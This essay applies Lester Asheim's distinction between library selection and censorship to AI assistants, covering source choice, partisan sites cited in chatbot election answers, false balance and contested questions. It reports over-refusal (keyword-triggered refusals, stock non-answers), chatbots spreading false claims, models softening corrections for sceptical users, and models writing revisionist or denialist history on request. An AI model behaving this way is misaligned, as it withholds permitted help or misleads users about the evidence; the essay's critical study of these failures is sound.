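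Asheim rejects scope as the difference between selection and censorship, even though a librarian controls a single building and customs officers guard a whole country. He argues that in many towns the library is the only real source of books, so a librarian's refusal has the same effect as a ban in that town. If scope were what mattered, a small-town library that passed over an expensive scholarly book would be censoring, while a big-city library that rejected a minority political opinion would not. He suspects most librarians would say the reverse.

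Libraries are also short of money and space, but Asheim thinks it would be dishonest to give only those reasons for rejecting books, because librarians would refuse some even with unlimited funds. They judge those books by the author's sincerity, the quality of the writing, the likely effect on readers and the customs of the community. Censors use the same standards, and all of them are easy to manipulate. People tend to find authors they agree with more sincere and better writers. Nobody in 1953 had solid evidence of how books affect readers, and local custom would have been a reason to reject Galileo's work.

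Asheim therefore argues that selectors and censors differ in how they apply the standards. He compares a surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life with a sadistic doctor who does it out of compulsion. Both patients lose a leg, but the doctors' reasons make these different acts. Similarly, a selector looks for reasons to keep a book, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it. Since almost no book is flawless, someone who starts by looking for faults can reject nearly anything. The selector judges the whole book, but the censor picks out words and passages, so that "four letters have outweighed five hundred pages". The censor may also look beyond the book's contents, which are what the selector considers, to the author's politics, race, religion or marriage. Finally, the selector trusts an intelligent adult to cope with the book, while the censor fears for weak or irrational readers.

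Asheim's account is uncomfortable for librarians who leave out books because they expect complaints. He considers them censors because they are thinking of their jobs instead of the books. He does allow patrons to attack a book's ideas and try to convince others that the ideas are false, as long as they leave others free to read it.

The contrast between trust and fear is the weakest part of Asheim's argument. He includes the likely effect on readers in librarians' standards for selection, but then treats worry about effects as the mark of a censor. A school librarian who keeps a violent novel away from six-year-olds is thinking about its effect on them, and few people would call that censorship. Asheim's other contrasts don't have this problem.

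### How to check a motive

Asheim anticipates the objection that the sadistic doctor would also say the amputation was necessary. He answers that false claims to a good motive do not prove that good motives never exist, and that we have to compare what people say with what they do. This is right, but he says little about how to make that comparison. He is reassured by how often censors attack libraries, which he takes as evidence that librarians are doing something different. But a librarian who stocked only one side's books would also attract attacks from the other side.

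The comparison with surgery is also flawed in an important way, because a patient knows that he has lost a leg, but a patron rarely learns which books the library decided not to buy.

A 1957 study by the sociologist Marjorie Fiske gave reason to doubt librarians' stated motives. Harmeyer's *Potential Collection Development Bias* summarizes the results of her interviews with 204 school and public librarians and administrators in California. Almost two-thirds of those who chose books said that controversy over a book or its author could stop them from buying it. Even among those who said they believed in the freedom to read, 40% sometimes took controversy into account, particularly if they could find a more "legitimate" reason for avoiding the book. Librarians can nearly always cite a tight budget as such a reason.

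A collection policy fixes the acceptable reasons for a decision before anyone has a particular book in mind, which is meant to make motives matter less. ALA's *Evaluating Library Collections* (1973), last amended in 2019, lists accuracy, currency, budget, relevance, content, usage and community interest. Under the same guidance, leaving out a book merely because it may be controversial is censorship. ALA's *Policies on Selecting Materials on Controversial Topics* offers wording that libraries can copy, including an example for public libraries in which neither an author's political views nor a local group's disapproval "automatically" decides whether a library includes an item.

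Suppose a library rejects a book that argues for less immigration, and the librarian cites low demand. Outsiders can't know her motives, but a patron can ask how many people requested the book and whether the library bought pro-immigration books with equally few requests. If it did, the librarian applied the rule unevenly, whatever her motives, and the patron has grounds for a formal complaint. This test is better than Asheim's in one respect, since it also detects bias the librarian is unaware of.

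The test works only if the criteria are good. "Community interest" is close to the local custom that Asheim distrusted, and a nervous librarian can use it as an excuse to leave a book out. Other criteria depend on outsiders. ALA advises school librarians to consider favourable reviews, which is sensible because nobody can read every new book. But if reviewers ignore one side's books, a librarian who follows the policy will ignore them too. Harmeyer cites a dissertation by Judy Serebnick, who found that books with more reviews were in more libraries.

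Some libraries also have no policy to check. *Are Public School Libraries Accomplishing Their Mission?* (McCluskey, 2023) cites a study of 99 American school districts by April Dawkins and Emily Eidson, who could not find a selection policy online for 19 of them. Only 73% of the policies they found named the person responsible for choosing books. American courts have not set a standard for selection either. In *Island Trees v. Pico*, a 1982 Supreme Court case, four justices wrote that school boards may not remove library books simply because they dislike the ideas in them. Those justices expressly left aside the choice of which books to add, although that is where a biased decision is hardest to notice.

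### What libraries stock

Researchers can search a catalogue without asking anyone about motives. For *Politics and Children's Books*, Slungaard Mumma (2024) searched the online catalogues of 6,631 public school libraries in spring 2022. She looked for hundreds of titles, including lists of books on LGBTQ subjects, race and abortion, and compared the holdings with how each area had voted in the 2020 presidential election.

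Libraries in conservative areas had fewer books from those lists, but more Christian fiction and more of the Dr. Seuss books that went out of publication in 2021 because of racist imagery. The table gives her main estimates from Brookings' *Politics and school libraries*. Each figure is the drop in the chance that a library holds a given title, with the drop relative to the average in brackets. A standard deviation measures how far areas typically differ from the average.

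| Libraries | Books | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| High schools, area one standard deviation more conservative | Race and racism | 3.2 (20%) |
| High schools, area one standard deviation more conservative | LGBTQ | 4.0 (12.9%) |
| Elementary and middle schools, area one standard deviation more conservative | LGBTQ | 1.9 (21%) |
| States with laws against teaching critical race theory | *The 1619 Project*, a history centred on slavery | 3.5 (46%) |
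| Elementary and middle schools, states restricting lessons on gender and sexuality | LGBTQ | 2.3 (25.6%) |
| High schools in districts with a book challenge in 2021–22 | Recent LGBTQ titles for young adults | 0.55 (55%) |

These gaps do not amount to bans. Even in the most conservative counties, 70% of elementary and middle schools had at least one title from the LGBTQ list, compared with 78% in the whole sample.

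Asheim's distinction is not enough to explain the local differences. A librarian in a conservative town may buy fewer LGBTQ books because fewer people ask for them, which is a legitimate criterion, or because she is afraid of the school board, and her catalogue would look the same in either case. The result on book challenges is more informative because Slungaard Mumma accounted for how many older LGBTQ titles each library already had. A library's earlier buying habits therefore cannot easily explain why it bought fewer new ones after a challenge. The evidence is still thin, and she calls it suggestive. There were 82 schools in challenged districts, and any given library had only about a 1% chance of holding the recent titles in the study.

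School Library Journal's *Censorship Attempts Will Have a Long-lasting Impact on School Library Collections* describes a survey of librarians in which 27% said that a formal challenge had influenced what they bought afterwards, and 97% said they weighed the effect of controversial subject matter when buying. The 27% is the more useful figure, because librarians can weigh controversy without giving in to it.

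Other researchers have asked whether libraries lean to one side overall. McCluskey, of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, searched a random sample of 200 school districts for eleven titles on race and American history. He found 133 schools with only liberal titles and 16 with only conservative ones. He found *Stamped*, a book on racism and antiracism, at 135 schools and *Woke Racism*, which argues against such books, at one.

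Harmeyer had found a similar lean on abortion. He asked ten judges, five from each side, to place eight books on a scale from very pro-life to very pro-choice. He then counted the copies listed in a shared catalogue covering 460 Californian libraries. From the 580 holdings recorded in November 1992, he concluded that libraries were three times as likely to collect the pro-choice books. Religious colleges leaned slightly the other way, but that finding rests on only 37 holdings.

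*Conservatives Censor Where It Counts*, an opinion piece in HxLibraries' newsletter, Heterodoxy in the Stacks, uses Asheim to accuse librarians of censorship. *Lawn Boy* was in 1,511 libraries, the fewest of the ten books that ALA listed as most challenged in 2021, while the most widely held recent conservative children's book in the comparison was in 718. People can only challenge a book that a library has already bought, so counts of challenges miss every book that librarians passed over. That is a good point about the statistics, but low holdings alone don't show that anyone rejected the conservative books for their politics.

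The Cato Institute's own summary of McCluskey's study includes several caveats. The publisher of *Stamped* gave copies away in 2021 as part of heavy marketing to schools. The conservative *Rush Revere* series, by the radio host Rush Limbaugh, also had significant marketing, but more to families than to schools. The other two conservative titles, *Woke Racism* and *Cynical Theories*, do not appear to have been specially promoted to schools, and *Cynical Theories* may be too hard for most teenagers. The study also left out most fiction and covered only eleven titles. However, librarians who donate to Democrats outnumber those who donate to Republicans by about nine to one, and review journals had covered the liberal titles more often and more favourably. The imbalance could come from librarians, reviewers, publishers or all three. A collection can become lopsided without anyone intending it,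 and so can an assistant's choice of sources.

### Refusing a topic, omitting a view, picking sources

Librarians applied Asheim's argument to software long before AI assistants existed. Around 2002, some libraries installed filters on their public computers and said that filtering was just a form of selection. Pinnell-Stevens disagreed in *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace*. Filter companies kept their lists of blocked sites secret, so librarians could not review the decisions. The filters were also designed to exclude objectionable pages rather than find good ones, and they stopped readers from judging for themselves.

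An assistant that refuses every question containing the word "abortion" would be a filter of this kind. It would give one word more weight than the rest of the request and assume that the user could not be trusted with an answer. An assistant closer to Asheim's selector would read the whole request and look for something useful to provide, even if it declined part of it. It would also give the same answer to a user who had mentioned being Catholic as to one who had mentioned being a feminist, since refusing only one of them would mean judging the person rather than the question.

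But an assistant that never refuses has problems too. NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sites, regularly tests how chatbots handle false claims in the news. In August 2025, ten leading chatbots spread false claims in 35% of tests, up from 18% a year earlier (NewsGuard, 2025). Over the same period, refusals fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025), and NewsGuard considered this a key reason for the rise. The models have changed since, but the trade-off between refusing and spreading false claims remains. An assistant that declines because it has no reliable information is applying ALA's criterion of accuracy. It should apply that criterion equally strictly, whichever side the doubtful claim would help.

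Omission is harder to judge, because a three-paragraph reply leaves out nearly everything. An assistant's makers can defend leaving out a view with little evidence behind it, though how much weight each view deserves is a separate question. Under Asheim's test, they cannot defend leaving out a view for fear that users will find it persuasive. The user sees the same reply in both cases. A library patron is slightly better off because she can search the catalogue and discover that a book is missing, whereas an assistant's user has no list of the views left out.

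Asheim's rule about judging content and not authors is hard to apply when an assistant picks sources for a summary. An assistant that skipped an accurate article because a conservative magazine published it would be doing what he condemned. But a reader often cannot tell from a news story alone whether the quotations are genuine or what the reporter left out, so who published the story and who paid for it are evidence about whether it is true. Asheim took his main examples from fiction, which isn't meant to report facts. His rule about judging the whole work is more helpful here, if the "work" is the entire website and not the single article.

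### One answer instead of a shelf

Asheim's selector has an advantage over any assistant because she does not need to reconcile the books she keeps. A library can own one history arguing that the atomic bombs made Japan surrender in 1945 and another arguing that the Soviet declaration of war did, without asserting either. An assistant asked why Japan surrendered cannot assert both that the bombs were decisive and that they were not.

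When two historians explain the same outcome by different events, an assistant can pick one explanation, which gives the user a clear answer but hides the dispute. It can write that both events played a part, but this is a third explanation that perhaps neither historian believes, even if it sounds fair. Or it can attribute each explanation to the historians who hold it and report what they disagree about. Attribution is the closest an assistant can come to shelving both historians' books, because it describes the claims without making them.

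Even so, the user gets only two sentences, while the patron can read 300 pages. The patron sees each historian's best evidence in the order the historian chose, but the assistant's user sees only the piece of evidence the assistant picked to represent the whole case. A weak summary can make a strong book look foolish, and the user wouldn't know without reading the book.

Mistakes in choosing sources also do more damage in an assistant's reply than in a library collection. If a librarian buys one unreliable book among twenty, the other nineteen are unaffected, and a patron can notice that it disagrees with them. An assistant may combine a claim from an unreliable page with facts from good ones in the same sentence, and the user cannot easily separate them unless the reply links to its sources and she follows the links.

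A company can avoid the problem by giving links instead of writing a reply. CyberScoop reported that in February 2026 Google's AI began to give only links for election questions asked in private-browsing mode, where it had previously written summaries. This is much like a librarian pointing to a shelf, although Google still decides which link comes first. Whether this helps people depends on the question. A voter comparing two candidates' tax plans may be better off reading the plans, but someone who wants to know when the polls close just needs the time and an official page to confirm it.

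Assistants often fail to mention even a state's official election website, a source a reference librarian would hardly need a policy to choose. States United published a study of nearly 1,000 AI answers to election questions, collected in the fall of 2025 and the following winter. ChatGPT mentioned the official site in 39.4% of its answers and Google AI in 55.6%.

### Partisan sites in election answers

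During the 2026 American midterm campaign, NewsGuard's analysts put election questions to seven chatbots and checked 168 answers for citations of twelve partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, six leaning left and six leaning right. They published the audit in Politico on 25 September 2026, and Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reported the figures.

Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site. Only one answer told the user that a site it cited was partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

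The rates ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok, with Copilot and Perplexity at 54.2%, Claude at 50%, Gemini at 41.7% and Meta AI at 37.5%. If the answers were split equally, each chatbot gave 24, so one answer changes a chatbot's rate by about four points and the order in the middle of the ranking means little. The questions were about the twelve sites, so the overall rate of 48.2% can't be generalized to all election questions. NewsGuard counted citations and did not test whether the answers were false or changed anyone's vote.

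NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result, because alarming findings about other chatbots are good for two of its products. One is a browser extension, sold for $4.95 a month, that displays NewsGuard's ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The other is its own chatbot, which uses only sources NewsGuard considers reliable.

But journalists without that interest found much the same thing. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for the American public broadcaster NPR that ChatGPT drew on such sites in answers about close races for the House of Representatives, while Google's products avoided promoting them. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected. One of the sites,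 the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. A reader could find nothing wrong with any one of those stories and miss the slant that is obvious from the full list, so an assistant needs to judge the whole site.

*Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes the results of a Washington Post test on the Ballot Brief, an election site that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofit groups, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round. A library that changed suppliers like this would normally have a record of who made the decision and why.

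A chatbot can cite one side more often without preferring it. In NewsGuard's audit, left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the progressive networks had also published much more during the period. Publishers have long tried to influence what libraries stock, as the free copies of *Stamped* show, but a librarian still has to decide to shelve each book. A search tool can pick up a new website without anyone deciding to include it.

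NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported a test, run with NewsGuard, in which chatbots failed less often than search engines. Both cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates. So someone who switches from chatbots to a search engine will not necessarily find better sources.

Careful source selection appears to make AI fact-checking much more accurate. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment that gave models curated evidence for each claim. The best setup scored 0.90 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy, up from 0.27 without that evidence. When models searched the web on their own, nearly 99% of their sources were credible by NewsGuard's ratings, but the mix still leaned left. A company's selection policy for its assistant would therefore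 need to cover the range of viewpoints as well as reliability, as ALA's model policies do.

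## Settled questions, contested questions and false balance

A selection policy that calls for a range of viewpoints doesn't settle how much room each should get. *Diverse and Inclusive Collections*, the American Library Association's current guidance, says a well-balanced collection "doesn't need to include every viewpoint in equal amounts". The document is an interpretation of the Library Bill of Rights that the association's council amended on 29 May 2025. It advises librarians to aim for "equity in content and ideas" and to consider structural inequalities and whether accurate, timely materials are available.

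A librarian can follow this newer text and the second article of the Library Bill of Rights, in which ALA asks libraries to provide material presenting all points of view, even though the newer text sounds like a retreat from it. The article is about whether the library includes a view at all, while the newer text is about how much material it holds on that view. A library with forty books on evolution and one on creationism follows both.

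Both the unequal amounts and the concern for accuracy predate the current interpretation. An earlier version, which SJCPL, a county library system, reproduces on its website, said that balance did not require a one-to-one match between viewpoints. The Library Bill of Rights also once contained a test of truth, protecting only books "of sound factual authority" from removal. ALA had never defined factual authority, so librarians could use the phrase to remove books they disliked, and the 1967 revision dropped it.

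Under a sample policy from the American Library Association, a public library tries to represent all sides of controversial issues, as far as materials, space and budget allow. A librarian applying the policy has to know which issues are controversial, but it includes no test for that. The makers of AI assistants need such a test too, because they tell their models to state clear facts plainly and to give balanced answers on contested questions.

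### Three tests for a contested question

Philosophers of education have argued for decades about when teachers should present a subject as open or closed. They call teaching "directive" when the teacher means to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, and "non-directive" when she means only to help them understand it (Tillson, 2017, *When to Teach for Belief*).

The simplest test of whether a question is controversial is whether people disagree about it. According to Bertucio's *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* (2016), Charles Bailey proposed this test in 1971 as the "behavioural criterion". Under Robert Dearden's stricter "epistemic criterion" of 1981, a question is controversial only if people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason". Michael Hand, the best-known defender of Dearden's criterion, argued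 in 2008 that a teacher who stays neutral wherever people disagree gives pupils the idea that agreement, rather than evidence, justifies a belief.

A third possibility is to ask whether the relevant experts disagree. *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy* (Petrovic, 2016) summarizes a similar proposal by Paul Anders and Nicholas Shudak, who would add an appeal to expert authority to Dearden's criterion and also require that the issue be prevalent in the students' own lives.

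| Question | Do people disagree? | Can informed people reasonably disagree? | Do the relevant experts disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did humans evolve from earlier species? | Yes | No | No |
| Are humans warming the climate? | Yes | No | Hardly at all |
| Is abortion wrong? | Yes | Yes | Depends on who counts as an expert |
| Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for moderate rises |

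The disagreement test wrongly treats evolution and climate change as contested. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 37% of Americans said that God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years or so, but their opinion isn't evidence about evolution. Anyone with enough money can also manufacture a dispute, as tobacco companies did over smoking and cancer. The test can also make a question look settled when people have stopped arguing about it but ought to continue. Petrovic cites Richard Hartsell and Susan Harden, who think this has happened in American schools of education with the resegregation of schools.

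Asking experts works well for evolution and climate change, and their answers can be counted. But nobody has the right sort of expertise to settle whether abortion is wrong. Embryologists agree about how a foetus develops, but this doesn't establish whether it has a right to life. If an assistant deferred to philosophers on moral questions, it would have to lean heavily to one side of one of the most bitter disputes in politics. In a large 2020 survey of academic philosophers, about 82% called a first-trimester abortion permissible and 13% impermissible. However, academic philosophers are unusually secular, and a doubter can't check their judgments by repeating a measurement.

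The minimum wage is hard to classify as settled or contested because it involves several questions. Economists can study how many jobs a rise eliminates, but they have no special authority on whether higher pay for many workers is worth fewer jobs for some. They disagree about the effects of moderate rises, though nearly all of them would expect a minimum of $100 an hour to destroy jobs. Climate change also involves both kinds of question, since the cause of the warming is settled and the right level of a carbon tax is contested.

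Dearden's test seems to give sensible results in every row, but only because the table takes for granted what is reasonable.

### Who decides what is reasonable

Dearden used "reason" to mean the public knowledge, standards and methods of checking that people have developed so far. Bertucio objects that no such shared body of knowledge exists for morals. He follows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought that the two sides of a modern moral dispute start from premises they have no common way to compare. If so, a teacher who declares a moral question closed is only stating her own preference. In practice the majority of teachers, or the loudest ones, will decide what counts as reasonable, and Dearden's test becomes the same as Bailey's.

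Hand replies that conscientious people do agree on most important questions, including which moral reasons are good ones. His favourite example makes this look optimistic. He argues that there are no reasonable arguments against homosexuality, so schools should not treat it as controversial. Many religious parents would say that its morality is an open question. Dearden had foreseen that serious people would disagree about whether something is controversial at all. He asked whether the outcome would simply depend on who could enforce his view, and did not find an answer. The debate continues. In *Revisited* (2025), Hand surveys the objections of the intervening years and defends the criterion against one he calls the "value worry".

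Bertucio is persuasive about morals but much less so about facts. A creationist and a biologist also disagree about whether evolution is settled, but they can examine the same fossils and DNA, and only the biologist can use his view to predict where new fossils will be found. For a factual question, an assistant can therefore ask whether the dissenters have evidence that survives checking by people who do not already share their view. It needs a more cautious rule for moral questions, and might call one settled only if hardly any serious tradition still defends the alternative, as with slavery. This rule will sometimes leave open a question that one side feels certain about, but the user will still get that side's reasons.

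An assistant also has less time to decide than most institutions. Wikipedia's editors, for example, can spend weeks arguing about one article. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that these editors have to choose which positions to exclude as fringe, but an AI system must make that choice for any question a user types.

Tillson would apply Dearden's test only to "momentous" claims, where people are harmed by believing the wrong thing. This is too narrow for direct questions, because someone who asks about a trivial fact should also get the truth. The restriction is more useful when a user mentions a false belief in passing. A user who gets the date of a film wrong usually doesn't need a correction, but a parent who has decided against a measles vaccine because she thinks it causes autism does, even if she only asked about school enrolment forms.

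Warnick and Smith think the choice between persuading and staying neutral is too crude, and argue for a "soft-directive" style of teaching. An assistant can do something similar by saying where the evidence points and still setting out the best opposing arguments, so the user can see why they fail.

### Books that are false

Holocaust denial is the usual example of why disagreement alone does not make a question contested. Deniers exist, so under Bailey's criterion, whether the Holocaust happened would be a fair subject for classroom debate. Bertucio cites a 2014 case in which Californian eighth-graders had to examine whether the Holocaust occurred or was propaganda invented for political and financial gain.

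The question is plainly settled on the other two tests, but that doesn't tell a librarian whether to own a book that denies the settled answer. Californian librarians had a similar argument thirty years earlier. In 1984 the California Library Association agreed to give the Holocaust denier David McCalden exhibit space and a meeting room at its conference, then cancelled the agreement after protests.

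*Untruth or Consequences*, a 1986 essay in *Library Journal* by the American librarian John Swan, argues that librarians have a duty to give the public access but are not responsible for certifying what is true. People who want the truth also need to be able to examine untruth. A student of antisemitism has to read what antisemites wrote, and someone who has heard a denier's claim may want to see it in full before reading a historian's reply. The argument draws a good deal on John Stuart Mill, who thought that people who never encounter an error forget why the truth is true. It also fits what librarians can do, since no one can check every book on chemistry, law and medieval history in a library.

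Swan later debated the matter with another librarian, Noel Peattie, in *The Freedom to Lie* (1989). There are several good objections to Swan's position. A small library that buys a denier's book has less to spend on accurate ones, and its patrons can usually borrow it from a university. A teenager who finds the denier's book beside Primo Levi's memoir of Auschwitz may take it for one historian's opinion. Mill's argument also fits honest mistakes better than deliberate lies. Deniers have misquoted some documents and ignored others, often to make Nazism respectable, and readers learn little about the Holocaust from comparing their work with real history.

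Swan seems right about research libraries, which need deniers' books as evidence of what deniers believe. The objections are stronger for a town library, where a librarian can reject such a book because it is inaccurate. Asheim would want to know that she applied the same standard to inaccurate books that offended nobody.

A library that does buy such books can still describe them correctly, so that patrons can find them without the cataloguer vouching for their claims. The Library of Congress uses the subject heading "Holocaust denial literature" for works that deny the Holocaust and "Holocaust denial" for works about the deniers. The Dewey system, which most public libraries use, has a class called "controversial knowledge" for subjects such as UFOs and hoaxes, and it puts creationist books under religion rather than biology.

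### When someone asks whether it happened

An assistant has to answer questions itself, whereas a library can offer books without endorsing what they say. If a user asks whether the Holocaust happened, the answer is yes. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, and the evidence includes the perpetrators' records, census figures, the camps and the testimony of thousands of survivors and guards. If the assistant wrote instead that "most historians" believe this while "others" question it, it would accurately report that some people disagree but badly mislead the user about what happened.

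Much of Swan's position still applies if the user asks for something else. An assistant can explain what deniers claim and why each claim is false. It can also help a student find a denier's original pamphlet, and it should do so without suspicion, as a librarian would. But librarians only supplied pamphlets that already existed, while an assistant can write a new one that is fluent, free of the old mistakes and ready to post that afternoon. Swan's argument about access doesn't require an assistant to do that.

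Treating every question about the Holocaust as settled would also be wrong. Historians disagree about when the Nazi leadership decided on total extermination, and their estimates of how many Jews were killed range from a little over five million to about six million. An assistant that refuses to discuss these disputes to avoid sounding like a denier fails the users who have read the most about the subject.

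A correct answer may not be enough for a user who already half believes a conspiracy theory. In *Of Conspiracy and Controversy*, Bezalel considers Dearden's criterion necessary but not sufficient for teaching about such theories, and wants teachers to also cultivate intellectual virtues. An AI assistant could do this simply by showing the user how a historian would check the claim.

### What false balance does to readers

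False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. It is most common in journalism, because reporters learn to quote both sides. Critics have long recommended that reporters also describe the "weight of evidence", so that readers hear from two opposing experts but also learn that nearly all other experts agree with one of them. A careful assistant does roughly the same by default, so it matters whether this approach works.

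Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested the effect of false balance under conditions that should have made expert consensus easy to judge. Everyone saw a table with the exact number of experts for, against and undecided. A control group saw only the table, while the "balance" group also read one real comment from each side and was told how Koehler had picked the comments. The first study used film critics' views of ten films from 2013, five that critics had mostly praised and five that had divided them. Other studies used a panel of economists and their views on economic policy. Participants were asked to judge how far the experts agreed, not to give their own opinions.

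Two short comments distorted the balance group's view of expert opinion, even though everyone in the group had the correct numbers in front of them. The group saw less agreement among the experts in general, and their ratings differed less between issues with a strong consensus and issues that divided the experts. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy.

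Koehler did not test what causes the effect, but he suggests several explanations. People may be bad at discounting a quotation even when they know that someone chose it for being unusual. Two opposed comments may also lead them to think of the experts as two camps and guess that opinion is split more evenly. Or the disagreement may make them feel unsure.

*When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reported more encouraging results from three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered participants' estimates of how much scientists agree, even when the consensus view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. But the drop disappeared among people who then read a statement about the weight of evidence, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the scientists'. Rapp told Northwestern University (2022) that once readers are reminded of the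 consensus, "they take that up and they use it".

These results conflict less than they seem to. Koehler's participants had to interpret a table of numbers for themselves, while Imundo and Rapp's read a statement in words after the contrarian argument. The topics also differed. Most people already have some idea of what climate scientists think, but no idea what critics thought of an unnamed film. An assistant's makers could reasonably conclude that a percentage in the middle of an answer is not enough. If the assistant includes a fringe argument, it should say afterward, in a plain sentence, that the evidence is against that argument. Often it can leave the fringe argument out, because the user did not ask for it.

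### False balance in AI answers

Researchers have begun to look for the same fault in AI systems. For *Just Asking Questions* (2025), FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues asked seven chat systems about nine conspiracy theories in November 2024, wording the questions as a casually curious person might. Two coders marked each reply for ten features, including "bothsidesing", which meant presenting conspiracy theories alongside verified information as if the two were equal.

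Most systems described each theory and then countered it with facts. Grok's "Fun Mode", since withdrawn from the menu, performed worst. Asked why Trump had been able to rig the 2024 election, it joked about smoke and fire and left the matter open. Gemini often refused to answer, giving a stock reply to 36 of the questions. Leading questions made little difference. The systems countered the theory in 78% of replies to leading questions and 73% of replies to neutral ones.

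The assassination of President Kennedy was the exception. Nearly every system presented a range of possible suspects, while the same systems firmly rejected the theory that the American government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. FitzGerald and colleagues regard the Kennedy answers as a failure of safeguards, because people who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others, but they concede that many questions about the assassination remain open. A House of Representatives inquiry concluded in 1979 that there had probably been a conspiracy, relying largely on a sound recording that other scientists later discredited. An assistant ought to say that the evidence points to Lee Harvey Oswald acting alone and also mention the 1979 finding, though a coder looking for bothsidesing might mark it down for mentioning that finding.

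In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test from 500 disputed events in 45 countries and regions. For each event they wrote a factual account and a "revisionist" one of the sort governments and political movements promote. For the 1957 Kyshtym nuclear disaster, for instance, the revisionist account is the Soviet story of a small industrial accident. They asked five medium-sized models to write about each event in eleven formats, including a fact check and a museum label, and had three other models judge the results.

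When requests were neutral, between 10.6% and 31.6% of a model's answers were not closer to the factual account. False balance was not the main reason. Of GPT-4.1-mini's weaker answers, 54.5% left out or softened the worst facts, for example by calling a genocide "population displacement", and 28.5% showed false balance. False balance accounted for 44.7% of Grok-3-mini's weaker answers, or very roughly one in twenty of all its answers. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and speeches went wrong most often. Readers have no way of noticing a massacre that an answer omits, whereas false balance at least shows them that there is a dispute.

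These numbers need careful reading because no historian helped write the accounts, and the judges counted an answer as falsely balanced even if it only gave opposing arguments on request. That is an odd reason to fault a model that was asked for debate notes. When Ortu and colleagues asked outright for the revisionist version, the models strayed from the facts in 80.7% to 96.9% of answers. This is more worrying because a model that writes a commemorative speech denying an atrocity creates new denialist material, which a librarian could not have supplied.

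An assistant may also present false balance because its training rewarded agreement. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested three small open models for this, using questions on climate change, vaccines and evolution from users who ranged from neutral to strongly sceptical. None of the models presented false balance. On climate change, Llama used about three times as many phrases asserting the consensus with strong sceptics as with neutral users. Qwen softened its tone but kept its position. Mistral's answers hardly changed, and Cheon's measurements of its internal activity suggest that it barely registered the user's doubts.

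But on vaccines, Llama's rebuttals of myths became slightly weaker when the user was sceptical. In five-turn conversations about climate change, its statements of basic fact weakened as the pressure grew, while its corrections of myths became firmer. Cheon had few questions of each kind in the longer conversations, and the models are far smaller than the ones most people use. A model can pass a test on one subject, with one question at a time, and still weaken its answers on another.

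The opposite error is to treat an open question as settled. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) required models to answer yes or no on a range of topics, and they nearly always did. The rate of balanced answers was zero in most conditions and never above 11%. The exceptions clustered on abortion and LGBT rights, where the models clearly tended to avoid a plain yes or no. Abortion suits a balanced answer on any of the three tests. "LGBT rights" is too broad to judge, since it covers both whether gay people should be free from violence, which is settled, and how sports leagues should set their rules, which is contested. Even a well-designed score for even-handedness could penalize a correct one-sided answer if it classed a settled question as contested.

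### "Should my town fluoridate its water?"

Many questions are partly settled and partly contested, and an assistant does better to separate the two parts. Suppose a user asks whether her town should add fluoride to its water. The question as a whole is contested on all three tests, but if the assistant therefore wrote a paragraph for each side, the settled facts would look like one side's talking points.

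Some facts about fluoride are settled. Fluoride protects teeth against decay, but too much of it while teeth are forming marks the enamel (fluorosis). Very high intake over many years damages bones. American towns that fluoridate their water aim for 0.7 milligrams per litre, far below the levels that cause bone disease.

Researchers do dispute how much fluoridation still reduces tooth decay. Studies from before 1975, when few people used fluoride toothpaste, found large benefits. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concluded in 2024 that the benefit in newer studies was about a quarter of a decayed baby tooth per child, and might be zero. Researchers also dispute whether fluoride affects children's intelligence. The US National Toxicology Program found in 2024, with "moderate confidence", that exposure above 1.5 milligrams per litre is associated with lower IQ. It did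 not have enough data to say whether 0.7 milligrams per litre has any effect.

The remaining disagreement is about values. Some people give the most weight to the fact that tap water reaches children who rarely see a dentist. Others object to a town adding something to the water for people's health when those who don't want it cannot easily avoid it. Dental research cannot settle this disagreement. Dental associations mostly recommend fluoridation, and an assistant that relied only on expert opinion would repeat their view of consent along with their knowledge of teeth.

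A good answer might read like this:

> Fluoride protects teeth, but adding it to water probably helps less than it used to, because most people now use fluoride toothpaste. A 2024 review estimated that it spares about one baby tooth from decay for every four children, and even that estimate was uncertain. At the level US towns use, some children get marks on their teeth, usually faint ones. Studies have linked levels more than twice as high to lower IQ in children, and scientists disagree about whether there is any risk at the usual level. Whether to fluoridate also depends on what you care about. Fluoridated water reaches children who don't get to a dentist, but people who don't want it can't easily opt out. It would help to find out how much fluoride your water has naturally, and how much tooth decay local children have.

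The assistant gives no verdict on fluoridation because the user has not said how she weighs consent against preventing tooth decay in children. If she says she cares most about poor families, the assistant can tell her that this priority favours fluoridation, especially if local children have a lot of decay.

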